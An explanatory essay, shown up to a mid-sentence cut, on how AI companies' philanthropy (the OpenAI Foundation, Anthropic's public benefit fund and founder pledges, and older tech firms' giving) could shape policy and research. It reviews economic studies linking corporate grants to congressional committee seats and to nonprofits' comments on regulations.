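# How AI Company Philanthropy Can Shape Policy and Research Agendas

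## Who gives, how much, and through what kinds of organisation

Corporate philanthropy is a company's giving of money, products or staff time to outside causes, either directly or through a charity it has set up. The practice is old, and its motives have usually been mixed. Companies give because their founders care about something, because employees like it, because it brings goodwill, and sometimes because it helps with government. AI companies started late, but their share prices have risen so fast that the foundations, founders and staff who hold those shares now rank among the largest donors in the world, or will if they give what they have promised. Many of their recipients work on AI. Universities, think tanks, community groups and safety researchers accept money from companies whose products they study and whose regulation they help to shape.

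A company can gain influence by giving money away. To tell whether it has, an outsider would need to know whether the company would have funded the recipient if it had nothing at stake before government, and whether the recipient would have said and studied the same things without the money. The size of the gift and the donor's stated purpose do not settle either question. Nobody observes these alternatives directly, so researchers infer them from the timing of gifts, from differences between groups that took money and groups that did not, or occasionally from internal documents made public by a lawsuit. To do this, they first need to know who holds the money, how much there is, and who approves the grants.

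### The legal forms

US law treats charity, lobbying and campaign spending as separate activities, though one company may do all three. Charity means giving money to organisations whose purposes the tax code recognises as a public benefit. Lobbying means trying to get officials to pass, change or drop a particular law or rule. Campaign spending aims to elect or defeat candidates, and the law bars charities from it.

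Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Most charitable money comes from individuals. Companies gave roughly $44 billion in 2024, well under a tenth of all giving, according to the annual survey Giving USA. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles political disclosures, counted about $4.4 billion of federal lobbying that year and projected spending of about $16 billion on the 2024 federal elections. Corporate giving was about ten times the lobbying total, so if a tenth of it were guided by companies' policy interests, that money would roughly equal everything spent on federal lobbying.

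A donor can choose among several kinds of vehicle, and the choice determines who picks the recipients.

| Form | Who decides where the money goes | An example among AI donors |
|---|---|---|
| Direct company grant | The company's managers, out of its own budget | Anthropic's grants to nonprofits that host its fellows |
| Corporate foundation: a charity that a company sets up and funds | The foundation's directors, whom the company usually picks | The Google Foundation |
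| Public charity | The charity's own board | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Private foundation | The founding donor and the directors that donor chooses | The Musk Foundation |
| Philanthropic LLC: an ordinary limited liability company that someone uses for giving | Whoever owns the LLC | The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund |
| Personal giving | The individual founder or employee | The pledges of Anthropic's founders |

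The rows overlap somewhat. "Corporate foundation" describes where the money comes from and is not a tax category; most corporate foundations are private foundations for tax purposes. Private foundations face stricter rules than public charities. They must pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, may not do business with their own insiders, and pay a heavy tax on any money they spend on lobbying. Together with those insiders, they may generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. Public charities are exempt from the payout rule and the shareholding limit, and they may lobby within limits. An LLC has almost no special rules, so its owner can use it to make grants, invest for profit and back political candidates, but it lacks a charity's tax exemption. Reporting requirements range from a public list of grants to nothing at all.

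Direct grants often come partly in credits, meaning free use of a company's AI models or computing power in place of money. In June, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's Claude Corps, a scheme of this kind that pays fellows to work inside nonprofits. At least 400 host organisations each receive $10,000 and free use of Claude, the company's AI model. The cash totals about $4 million. The credits are harder to value because the company sets the list price and its own cost is probably lower. Unlike recipients of cash alone, recipients of credits also learn to work with the donor's product.

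### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that turned its business into a for-profit company and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with formal control and a large block of shares. The size of that holding became public on 1 December 2026, when The New York Times reported on OpenAI's first tax filing since the change. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the article at length. On 31 December 2025 the foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to further shares worth about $26.8 billion, a total of $167 billion. It had begun 2025 with about $14 million on hand. OpenAI had put the equity stake, excluding the share rights, at about 26% in October 2025, so the filing implies that the whole company was worth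 roughly $540 billion.

This makes the foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University, the Kaiser Permanente hospitals, and the two biggest private foundations, the Lilly Endowment and the Gates Foundation. According to the Times, the figure had almost certainly risen during 2026 as investors kept raising their valuations of OpenAI.

The nonprofit gave $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. The 2025 grants went to more than 200 organisations, many of them community groups, and averaged about $200,000 each. They equalled about one four-thousandth of the foundation's year-end holdings. That comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation had held its stake in this form for only two months by then, and it cannot hand out unlisted shares like cash.

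The larger figures quoted for the foundation measure different things. When OpenAI announced its restructuring, it also announced a $25 billion commitment, with no timetable, to health research and what it calls AI resilience (roughly, protecting society against harm from AI). The foundation planned $1 billion of grants for 2026. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (IT之家, 2026) reports that by early December it had approved commitments of $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. Recipients have therefore received between one and four percent of the $25 billion. That is also at least several times what the organisation gave in all of 2025, and the rate of giving is rising.

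The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so two rules for private foundations don't apply to it. If they did, the 5% rule applied to $167 billion would require it to give roughly $8 billion a year, and it would also have to sell down its 26% stake or find an exemption. OpenAI argues that the shares give a charity control over a powerful technology, and that a forced sale would end that control. The drawback is that the public has no legal claim on any particular pace of giving.

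The foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, so a charity formally governs a business. But when the restructuring took effect, nearly the same people sat on both boards, including Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. A director on both boards who votes on a foundation grant to a group that criticises OpenAI therefore also owes duties to OpenAI's business. This conflict between the two roles is a reason to examine the grants closely, but it does not by itself establish that the company's interests affected who received them.

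### Anthropic's fund and its shareholders' pledges

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no parent charity. This makes it a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside returns to stockholders. All of its giving is in its own stock, through a company fund, pledges by the founders, and a matching programme for staff. This is equity-linked giving, meaning that the size of the donations depends on the share price.

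Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026 in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). If stockholders approve, the fund will receive 5% of the company's shares. The board may add a further 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic named large donations to conventional nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations" as possible uses. Its main example of such a population was workers displaced by AI. The company had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing effects on the labour market.

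Anthropic chose a wholly owned LLC over a charity, and gave flexibility between different forms of giving as its reason. A foundation's assets belong to the foundation, but the fund's shares sit in a subsidiary of the company that issued them. Until the LLC sells the shares or gives them away, whoever runs Anthropic runs the fund. After the stock market listing, that means a board of seven, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, and the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of that vote through a single special share. OpenAI has the reverse arrangement, in which a charity appoints the company's board.

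Anthropic also promised that none of the equity in the LLC will go to lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. The law allows an LLC to do both, so the restriction is voluntary and depends on the company keeping its promise. It covers the fund's shares but not the company's other money. It also leaves open whether the fund can make a grant to a research institute that spends part of its time arguing for particular AI laws, a case that will probably come up early. Such a grant is neither lobbying by the fund nor a political donation in the ordinary sense.

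Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) that the company had yet to disclose who would oversee the fund or receive its support, and that it still needed stockholders' approval. It is unclear whether the stockholders have since given it. The company listed on 19 November 2026, and on 22 November the Associated Press report *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) still said that Anthropic "plans to dedicate" the shares. If the plan goes to a general vote after the listing, the founders can approve it without anyone else's votes.

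The escalating stake is easier to follow with numbers. Take the 5% to be worth $48 billion, which puts the whole company at $960 billion, close to the $965 billion at which investors valued it in May 2026. Let the value rise by half, to $1.44 trillion, and let the board add its 2%. The fund then holds 7%, or about $101 billion. After another rise by half, to $2.16 trillion, it holds 9%, or about $194 billion. In general, after *n* steps the fund is worth

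960 × 1.5ⁿ × (0.05 + 0.02*n*) billion dollars,

so a company that has grown to 2.25 times its starting value has a fund about four times as large. All of this is before dilution, the shrinking of every existing percentage when a company issues new shares. It also assumes that the steps compound. One could equally read "every 50% increase" as half of the original baseline each time, in which case the second step arrives sooner, at $1.92 trillion, and the 9% is worth about $173 billion at that point.

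Anthropic has not disclosed the baseline, an omission that The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an editorial from a machine-run news site, pointed out two days after the announcement. Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the company then went public at $1.5 trillion. If the baseline is the May valuation, the company's value has already risen by about 55%, and the board could add the first 2% now, worth about $30 billion at the offering price. If the baseline is the offering price, the board cannot add anything yet. Either way, any increase is at the board's discretion.

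Dilution of the fund's stake has probably begun as well. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fund's holding as about 847 million non-voting shares. At $83 a share, a $1.5 trillion company has about 18 billion shares, so the fund's stake is closer to 4.7% than 5%. That is consistent with the company fixing the fund's number of shares before it issued new stock in the offering.

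The founders' pledges are larger than the fund. All seven have said they will give away 80% of their equity (some reports give the figure as "80% of their wealth", which may not be the same). Together they held about $99 billion at the last private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*), and at the offering price the pledged part alone was worth $112 billion. In its filing for the listing, the company called the pledge voluntary and revocable (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Each founder decides when to give and to whom, and can later change those plans. The founders can also give away their equity without giving up control, because the special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote has no economic rights (Anthropic, 2026, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*).

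Staff can pledge shares too, and the company matches them three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. About half of the employees take part, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). In matching programmes, the company usually gives to the charity the employee chooses, which spreads the decisions over many people. But those people all work for the company, and a staff with shared views about AI will probably favour a fairly narrow set of causes. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

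Faisal relays an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that the giving could include $80 billion in the fund, $23 billion in staff pledges and $53 billion in company matches. That is $156 billion, about a quarter of what Americans give to charity in a year, and the founders' $112 billion would be additional. Converted back into shares, the combined total is about 18% of the company as it stood before the offering, close to the "roughly 20%" figure that Anthropic gave in October. Almost none of it has reached a charity, and its value changes daily. The stock closed at $97.17 on its first day of trading and $88.91 on its second, which cut the fund's value by about $7 billion. Nonprofits that expect support in shares gain a financial interest in the share price, which is awkward for any that test or criticise the company's models.

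The only figure for the whole industry is a rough guess. Nan Ransohoff, who runs public goods work at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the valuations of the leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Pollard reasonably calls this "napkin math". If the estimate is even half right, people whose wealth comes from AI would soon supply about 3% of American giving, and a far higher share in small fields such as AI safety, where a few million dollars can fund an entire organisation.

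### The older technology companies

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also give, mostly out of current budgets, and their own products make up a large part of what they donate. In a letter accompanying Google's 2004 stock market listing, its founders said they intended to put about 1% of the company's equity and profits into philanthropy, a smaller precursor to Anthropic's 5%. The result was Google.org, which combines a department of the company with a conventional foundation. In 2024 it announced a $75 million fund to train Americans to use AI.

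In July 2025, Microsoft brought its giving together in a programme called Elevate and promised $4 billion over five years to schools, community colleges and nonprofits, partly in cash and partly in AI and cloud services. In 2024, Amazon announced $110 million in credits for university researchers to work on Trainium, its own AI chip. Meta has made grants of up to $500,000 each to organisations that build on Llama, its family of AI models.

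The largest philanthropy linked to Meta is the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, an LLC that Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, own personally. In 2015 they pledged to give 99% of their shares in the company, then worth about $45 billion, through it. Critics objected at the time that an LLC could lobby and invest with few of a foundation's duties, and the same objection now applies to Anthropic's fund. However, a company owns Anthropic's fund, so its grants are corporate decisions, unlike those of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative.

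Some donors also own stakes in other AI companies. According to Zinner's reading of the prospectus, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google held 13.4%. A think tank that takes Google's money and writes about Anthropic is therefore writing about one of its donor's larger investments, and readers who didn't already know about the stake would not learn of it from a list of the think tank's funders.

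### Four routes from money to influence

Giving on this scale could affect policy and research in four ways. A company can gain access to officials by supporting charities they care about, which makes them more willing to listen. It can fund organisations that go on to comment on the rules it faces, so that regulators hear its position from several sources. It can also give to protect its reputation, so that the public and the press judge it more gently when something goes wrong. Finally, its money can change research agendas, because scholars need salaries and computing power and tend to work on what somebody will fund.

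Arguments about "bought research" often blur two effects. An agenda effect is a change in which questions people study or campaign on, caused by who pays. A funding effect is a tendency of sponsored studies to reach results or conclusions that suit the sponsor. Suppose an AI company funds twenty projects on how its models might help a terrorist build a weapon and none on whether a few companies hold too much of the market. All twenty may be honest and correct, with no funding effect. There may still be a large agenda effect if the researchers would otherwise have studied market power, but there is none if they would have studied weapons anyway. Now suppose the company and a government agency each fund ten studies of how many jobs a given model will displace, and the company's studies give lower estimates. That pattern points to a funding effect, though one would still want to know whether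 the two sets of studies used the same methods and whether the company withheld any high estimates.

Both effects can come from selection, in which a donor gains influence by choosing whom to fund, without changing anyone's mind. For example, a company can fund economists who already expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys. These economists can truthfully say that the money did not change their views, but it gives their side of the debate assistants, conferences and time to write that the other side does not get. Asking grantees whether they felt pressure will not reveal this influence, and a clause guaranteeing their independence will not prevent it. The useful evidence is the list of rejected applicants, which donors seldom publish.

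## Giving to charities that matter to politicians

A company that wants a lawmaker's goodwill can donate to the lawmaker's campaign, but US law limits such donations and makes them public. It can also pay for a youth centre in the lawmaker's district. No limit applies to that gift, the company can deduct it from its taxable income, and few voters will connect it with a bill. The lawmaker benefits too, because members of Congress like to claim credit for local improvements. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), an article in the American Economic Review, provides the best evidence on how much corporate giving is meant to win lawmakers' goodwill.

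One of the paper's examples is a $6,000 grant that the Walmart Foundation made in 2010 to the Joe Baca Foundation, a charity in the California district of Congressman Joe Baca. Baca sat on the House Financial Services Committee, and Walmart was lobbying over the fees that card companies charge shops. This case alone proves very little, because Walmart funds so many charities that some are bound to be close to a useful congressman. The paper therefore looks for a pattern across hundreds of companies.

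### The data

They collected the 1998 to 2014 tax returns of 324 foundations attached to companies in the S&P 500 or Fortune 500. The returns list every grant above about $4,000. The average foundation gave nearly $6 million a year to 125 recipients. The researchers used each recipient's address to place it in a congressional district. They measured campaign giving by the donations of each company's political action committee (PAC), a fund that collects money from a company's staff and shareholders and gives it to candidates.

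The study used lobbying reports to link companies to politicians. Companies must report which issues they lobby on, and the study took the issue (or issues) on which each company spent most. It then matched each issue to the committees that oversee it and the representatives who sit on those committees. For every company, district and two-year Congress, it counted how many of the company's main issues the local representative's committees oversee. The count is usually zero, and it changes when a representative joins or leaves a committee or when a company's main lobbying issues change.

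### Committee seats, departures and board seats

Suppose a bank lobbies mainly on financial regulation, and a representative from Ohio joins the Financial Services Committee. Does the bank's foundation now give more to charities in her district? The authors estimated

ln(1 + giving) = β × ln(1 + issues covered) + controls + error,

once for charitable grants and once for PAC donations. Here β is roughly the percentage by which giving rises when the number of issues covered rises by 1%.

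The analysis relies on three sets of controls. The first removes each company's usual level of giving to each district, so a bank's long-standing support for charities near its headquarters does not count as evidence. The second removes anything that affected all companies' giving to a district in a given Congress, such as a flood or a local boom. The third removes changes in a company's total giving. With these controls, the analysis tests whether a company shifts money towards a district when the district's representative becomes more useful to the company.

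Companies did shift money, with an estimated β of 0.040 (standard error 0.015) for charitable grants and 0.637 (standard error 0.016) for PAC donations. The charitable response is small in percentage terms but applies to much larger sums. Over a two-year Congress, the average company gave $21,360 to charities in a district, and its PAC gave the representative $509. A 10% rise in issues covered therefore goes with about $85 more in grants and $32 more in campaign money. Both responses were at least 30 to 40% larger for committee chairs and the senior members of the minority party, who have the most power over bills. Grants for education and human services responded most, while the responses for health, the environment and the arts were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

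The second test uses cases where a representative retires, dies in office or loses a primary, and a newcomer with little seniority takes over the district. If companies had been giving partly to please the old member, their giving should fall as that member's career ends and recover as the successor gains rank. Giving followed this pattern in districts with exactly one departure in the period. In the departing member's last term, charitable giving to the district fell by about 5% and PAC donations by about 27%. The drop in charitable giving is stronger evidence of a political motive, because the district's charities need as much money as before, while a retiring member has no campaign to fund. However, this test can't include the control for local events, so a plant closure that coincided with a retirement could contribute to the drop.

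The third test was based on personal connections. Members of Congress must disclose the positions they hold in outside organisations, and their disclosure forms linked 451 members to 1,087 nonprofits, often through a seat on the board. The average nonprofit with such a link received grants from about five of the corporate foundations during the period, compared with 0.08 for other nonprofits. Adjusting for size, city and type of work narrowed the gap only slightly, to about 4.6 foundations.

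The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Corporations use charitable giving to influence lawmakers, study finds* overstates the study's finding by reporting that gifts to a charity "increased nearly sixfold" when a lawmaker sat on its board. The sixfold figure compares different charities, and lawmakers probably join the boards of prominent ones that would attract corporate money anyway. The researchers had no reliable dates for when lawmakers joined, so they could not compare a charity's income before and after.

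In a stricter comparison within the linked group, they followed each pair of foundation and charity over time. In years when the connected member's committees covered the company's issues, a grant became more likely, by about 3.5% for each additional issue, from a base chance of 0.43% a year. They measured the connection in four ways. Two of the results were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, one only at the 10% level, and one at neither. I would put less weight on the board results, which the press found more striking, than on the committee results.

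### From the responses to 6.3%

The paper uses a model to convert these responses into an amount of money. In the model, a company has two tools for influencing policy, PAC donations (P) and politically motivated giving (C), and a relevant committee seat (A) makes a dollar of either tool more effective in the same proportion. For example, if influence equals A × C^α × P^β, with α + β below 1, the company's best choices of C and P are both proportional to A^(1/(1 − α − β)), so both rise by the same percentage when A rises. Two further assumptions are that all PAC money is political and that the rest of a company's charity does not respond to committee seats.

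The observed response of charity is then the political share, *s*, multiplied by the response of political money:

0.040 = *s* × 0.637, so *s* = 0.063, or 6.3%.

US companies gave about $18 billion to charity in 2014. The politically motivated share, 6.3%, comes to $1.13 billion, which the article puts at 2.5 times annual PAC contributions and 35% of the $3.2 billion that lobbying clients spent in Washington that year. The arithmetic for the lobbying comparison is correct, but the PAC comparison is less certain because the article describes $464 million in one place as the PAC total for 2013 and 2014 together and in another as the total for each year. If the first description is correct, politically motivated giving was nearly five times annual PAC contributions.

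The $1.13 billion estimate is also extrapolated from corporate foundations to all corporate giving. Foundations gave only about $5.5 billion of the $18 billion, and companies gave the rest directly, without having to name the recipients. The political part of foundation giving alone comes to about $350 million. The paper suggests that direct gifts may be at least as political, because a company with something to hide would avoid its foundation. That is plausible, but nobody can check it without records of the direct gifts.

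The 95% confidence interval for the share runs from 2.7% to 10.4%, and the choice of controls moves the estimate further than that.

| Version | Response of charity | Response of PAC money | Implied political share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 working paper | 0.053 | 0.742 | 7.1% |
| 2020 article, without the control for a company's total giving | 0.089 | 0.559 | 15.9% |
| 2020 article, all controls | 0.040 | 0.637 | 6.3% |

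The working paper, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018), used a slightly different sample of 320 foundations and controlled only for each company's usual giving to each district and for nationwide changes over time. The published version also controlled for local events and each company's total giving, and both responses changed. The 6.3% is the cautious choice because it comes from the strictest version, which measures only shifts in giving between districts. If companies with more at stake in Congress raise their charitable budgets everywhere, that increase is left out.

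The 6.3% estimate depends just as much on the assumption that a committee seat raises the value of campaign and charitable dollars equally. If the seat raises the value of a campaign dollar twice as much as that of a charitable dollar, the political share doubles to 12.6%. If it raises the value of a charitable dollar more, the share falls below 6.3%. The authors had no evidence either way. A more technical worry is that over 90% of the combinations of company, district and Congress contain no grants, and logarithms of one plus a number behave oddly with so many zeros. The authors varied the added constant and found that both responses changed in proportion, so their ratio stayed the same.

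### Rival explanations

The most obvious innocent explanation is geography. Banks have staff in New York, New York's representatives like to sit on the Financial Services Committee, and banks support New York charities. The controls account for this and for any stable friendship between a company and a politician. Changes in a company's business are harder to rule out. A firm expanding into health care might begin to lobby on health and to fund charities near its new hospitals, in districts whose representatives have just joined health committees. This concern matters because more than half of the variation in the authors' count came from changes in what companies lobbied on. When the authors held each company's issues fixed and let only the committee seats change, the responses shrank slightly but remained statistically significant.

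Redrawn district boundaries offer a cleaner check, because after each census some charities acquire a new representative without moving. Among those charities, responses were slightly larger than in the full sample. In another check, which analysed grants charity by charity with the strictest controls, the effect of the district's representative lost statistical significance, although the effect of personal ties survived. The researchers argue, using simulations, that a company which rotates its gifts among several charities in one district would produce this weakening. They are probably right, but someone should test this independently, and they have deposited their data for anyone who wants to do so.

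Even if the pattern is causal, the tax returns do not show who started the exchange. They would look the same whether a company offered a grant to please a newly powerful representative or the representative asked for it and the company felt unable to refuse.

The study also did not track what the politicians did next. It measured where the money went, had no data on votes, amendments or meetings, and describes its results as "falling short of a smoking gun". The same researchers examined the other side of the exchange in a separate study of nonprofits' comments on regulations. A company can spend money on influence without gaining any, so evidence that it sought influence is weaker than evidence that it got it. The gifts may also have done plenty of good. Co-author Raymond Fisman told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the researchers were concerned with distorted political incentives and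 had not judged the merits of the contributions.

The remaining 93.7% may also include politically motivated giving, because the model classes giving as "non-political" if it does not move with House committee seats. If a company funds the same senator's favourite hospital every year for two decades, those gifts add nothing to the 6.3%, because the model controls for constant relationships. The 6.3% also excludes gifts meant to please governors, regulators or a president, and gifts meant to improve the company's standing with the public. Because the figure is a share of total giving, it cannot be used to label a particular grant as political.

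The sample also limits the result. It covers large, established US companies with foundations, and the main test covers only the House of Representatives. The article gives no separate result for technology companies. Applying 6.3% to the roughly $44 billion that companies gave in 2024 gives about $2.8 billion, but that assumes the share hasn't changed in a decade.

### Related evidence on money and access

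No independent replication of the study seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest related work is Teso's, on business leaders' personal campaign donations. *Do Unions Shape Political Ideologies at Work?* (2022) summarises it as finding that a business leader becomes more likely to donate to a member of Congress who joins a committee relevant to the leader's company. But Teso attributed only 13% of the gap in donations between relevant and other politicians to influence-seeking. That percentage is not comparable with the 6.3%, which is a share of all charitable dollars. Both studies find that giving responds to committee seats, but that the seats don't explain most of it.

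The strongest evidence on whether money buys access concerns campaign donors. In a randomised experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked congressional offices to meet its local members who had donated to campaigns, but told only some of the offices about the donations. The offices that were told made senior people available three to four times as often. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment with charitable gifts. Such gifts might have a weaker effect because the money doesn't reach the campaign, but a gift to a charity that the politician founded could matter more than a modest campaign cheque.

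### When the official asks for the gift

In California, records sometimes show who started the exchange. Under state law, a "behested payment" is one made to a third party at an elected official's request for a charitable, legislative or governmental purpose. These payments have no size limit, but the official must report them once a single source has paid $5,000 in a calendar year, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Behested Payment Reporting Fact Sheet* (2026). Since January 2026, officials have not had to report most payments that follow a public appeal, such as a televised appeal after a fire.

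Technology companies give in this way, though not on a large scale. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) counted 34 such payments by Meta in 2025, made at the request of officials including Governor Gavin Newsom and legislators of both parties. The payments totaled $1,245,000 and averaged about $37,000, while Meta's direct campaign donations to a group of 20 sitting legislators were at most $5,900 each. The requested payments made up about 4% of the nearly $30 million that Meta spent to influence state politics that year.

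Google made one such payment, of $10,000, in June 2025 at the request of Senator Scott Wiener. The legislature was then considering SB 53, Wiener's bill on large AI models. The timing looks awkward, but the payment was trivial beside the $3.5 million Google spent on state lobbying that year, and the bill became law. Wiener's office did not respond to CalMatters. A spokesperson for Newsom said that such contributions "do not influence the governor or any state decision-making".

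The reporting form requires officials to say whether the payer had business before their agency in the previous 12 months, but the commission's definition of such business covers contracts, licences and permits and leaves out general legislation. A company can therefore pay a charity at a legislator's request while that legislator is writing an AI bill, and the legislator need not mention the bill on the form.

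The Center Square, a news service that matched donors to lobbying filings and state contracts, found that California governor Gavin Newsom had requested more than $347 million in donations since 2010, including $4.28 million for a nonprofit that his wife founded. One insurer gave $20 million at officials' request in 2020 and received a no-bid state contract worth up to $15 million the next year. The sequence is worth investigating, but 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic, when the state needed both donations and emergency contractors. Jonathan Mehta Stein of the campaign group California Common Cause said in the Los Angeles Times' *Big donors, bigger winners* (2021) that officials often use these requests to bring private money to urgent public problems, but that the requests also create a perception that donors are currying favour.

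At the federal level, the largest known gifts of this kind from companies in the AI business are for a new White House ballroom. President Trump recruited donors himself, CNN reported, and their tax-deductible donations go through a nonprofit, the Trust for the National Mall. In October 2025 the White House released a list of 37 donors but left out most of the amounts, according to Fortune (2025). A year later The Washington Post obtained a confidential list that included them. Nvidia and Apple each gave $25 million (Stanciuc, 2026), while Microsoft committed $10 million and Amazon $5 million (Bishop, 2026). Google's $22 million came from the settlement of a lawsuit Trump brought over his YouTube ban. Technology companies and their executives committed more than $126 million of the $333 million raised, according to a 2026 press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against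 the largest technology companies.

These donors have a lot at stake in federal AI policy. GoLocalProv's *Trump Ballroom Donors Poised to Benefit from AI Plan They Helped Shape* notes that Alphabet, Microsoft and Palantir had sent recommendations for the administration's AI Action Plan. The administration published that plan in July 2025, the same month it announced the ballroom, so the gifts probably came too late to affect it, but they could still affect later decisions. A White House spokesman, Davis Ingle, told Fortune (2026) that the critics were alleging "fake conflicts of interests" and would also complain if taxpayers paid. His response defends private funding in general but doesn't address what the donors expected, or feared would happen if they declined. The committee test doesn't help here, because there is only one president and he matters to all of these companies at once.

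### Running the test on AI companies

Nobody seems to have published a version of the committee test for AI company giving. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund are too new to have much of a record.

Most of the data needed for such a study already exist. Researchers would take the published lists of grantees, place each recipient in a district, and search officials' disclosures for personal ties. The many available lobbying reports would show which issues each company lobbies on. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with some of the biggest increases at OpenAI and Anthropic. Committee assignments will change when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and researchers could compare grants before and after.

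In a positive result, a company's grants to an official's district, or to a charity with the official on its board, would rise after the official gained power over AI policy. They would rise more than the same company's grants elsewhere and more than other donors' grants to the same district or charity, and they would fall again when the official left the post. Heavy giving in San Francisco would not count as evidence, because several of the companies have their headquarters there. Researchers would also need to choose the relevant committees in advance, since almost any committee could justify a hearing on AI.

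Campaign money is a weaker benchmark for AI companies because some of their political giving goes to groups that pool it. For example, Sludge's *AI companies are funding the AGs investigating them* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association in May 2026 and that OpenAI had given it $75,000 a year earlier. Researchers can't assign such a gift to one attorney general. Without a measured change in campaign giving to divide by, they could detect politically motivated charitable giving but could not estimate its share of the total.

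The biggest obstacle is sample size. Bertrand and colleagues needed about 618,000 observations to estimate a response of 0.040 with a standard error of 0.015. Following one foundation across 435 districts and two Congresses gives only 870 observations. If its grants are about as noisy as those in their study, the standard error would be around 0.4, ten times the effect they found. Pooling ten companies would lower it to about 0.13, still three times the effect. Finding "no political pattern" in the early AI grants would therefore be almost no evidence that the pattern is absent, because a sample this small could reveal only a response many times stronger than in other industries.

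State politics may offer a better chance, because the ties are closer and California already publishes a searchable record of behested payments|.

Researchers could check whether a company donates more often at the request of legislators who have just joined a committee that handles AI bills. They would also need data on the requests the company turned down, which nobody collects. Without that data, it is hard to distinguish a company that donates whenever any official asks from one that donates only when the official writes AI law.

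## Grantees that speak on their donors' regulations

Companies, nonprofits and agencies all set out their arguments about federal regulation in public documents. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched corporate grants with public comments on draft rules to find out whether nonprofits back their donors before regulators, and whether regulators respond. Brad Hackinen wrote it with the four economists from the committee-seat study.

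### Why a nonprofit's comment carries weight

Congress leaves much of the detail of its laws to agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a rule must publish a draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and let anyone comment, usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency has to consider the comments but need not follow them. It publishes the final rule with a discussion of how it dealt with them. Courts can throw out a rule if the agency skipped these steps, so officials have a legal reason to read the comments.

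The best-informed commenters on a proposed regulation often have the most to gain. A power company knows what an efficiency standard would cost but has a reason to exaggerate the cost. Officials therefore look for confirmation from someone who doesn't stand to profit, such as a nonprofit with relevant expertise or one that represents people whose interests usually conflict with the company's.

Evidence from Congress suggests that an unlikely ally helps a lobbying effort more than another company from the same industry does. Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier* describes a study in which the political scientist Geoff Lorenz examined 13,000 organisations' positions on 4,700 bills. Committees were more likely to consider a bill when its supporters represented more kinds of interest than its opponents did. Going from below-average to above-average diversity of interests raised the chance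 of consideration by 9 percentage points, while the number of supporters and their campaign contributions made no measurable difference. Agencies may behave differently from committees, but they also need to find out how widely people share a view.

### Matching grants to comments

Nobody keeps a list that connects a company's charitable grants to what the recipients tell regulators, so the researchers had to build one. They started with 1,397 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500 between 1995 and 2016, and found 645 foundations belonging to 532 of them. Because the foundations' tax forms give each recipient's name, city and state but not its tax identification number, the researchers matched names and places against the official register of nonprofits.

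They then collected the comments posted on the government's rulemaking website from 2003 to 2016. A program extracted the commenters' names and found 981,232 comments that seemed to come from organisations. Another program matched those names to the companies and grantees, allowing for variant spellings, and the researchers corrected some matches by hand. They found that 892 companies and about 11,000 grantees had commented at least once. Boeing commented on 1,174 rules, but the median company commented on five and the median grantee on one.

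For about a tenth of the average company's comments, a nonprofit that the company had funded in the same or the previous year commented on the same rule. The companies gave roughly $251 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as they did, and spent an estimated $538 million a year lobbying the agencies in the study. The $251 million includes every grant to such a nonprofit, so it is not an estimate of what the companies spent on influence. For example, a gift for a new hospital wing counts in full if the hospital and the donor once commented on the same Medicare rule.

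*The Political Power of Firms*, a later paper by two of the same researchers (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025), uses a narrower measure. It adds up the political tools of S&P 500 companies, including lobbying, campaign money and connections, and counts only the politically motivated part of charity (the share that the committee study put at 6.3%). The total averaged about $7 million per company in 2015–16, or around 0.05% of revenue.

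### Commenting on the same rule

The first test took every possible pair of a company and a nonprofit in every year, about 122 million combinations, and estimated

both comment on the same rule = β × recent grant + controls + error,

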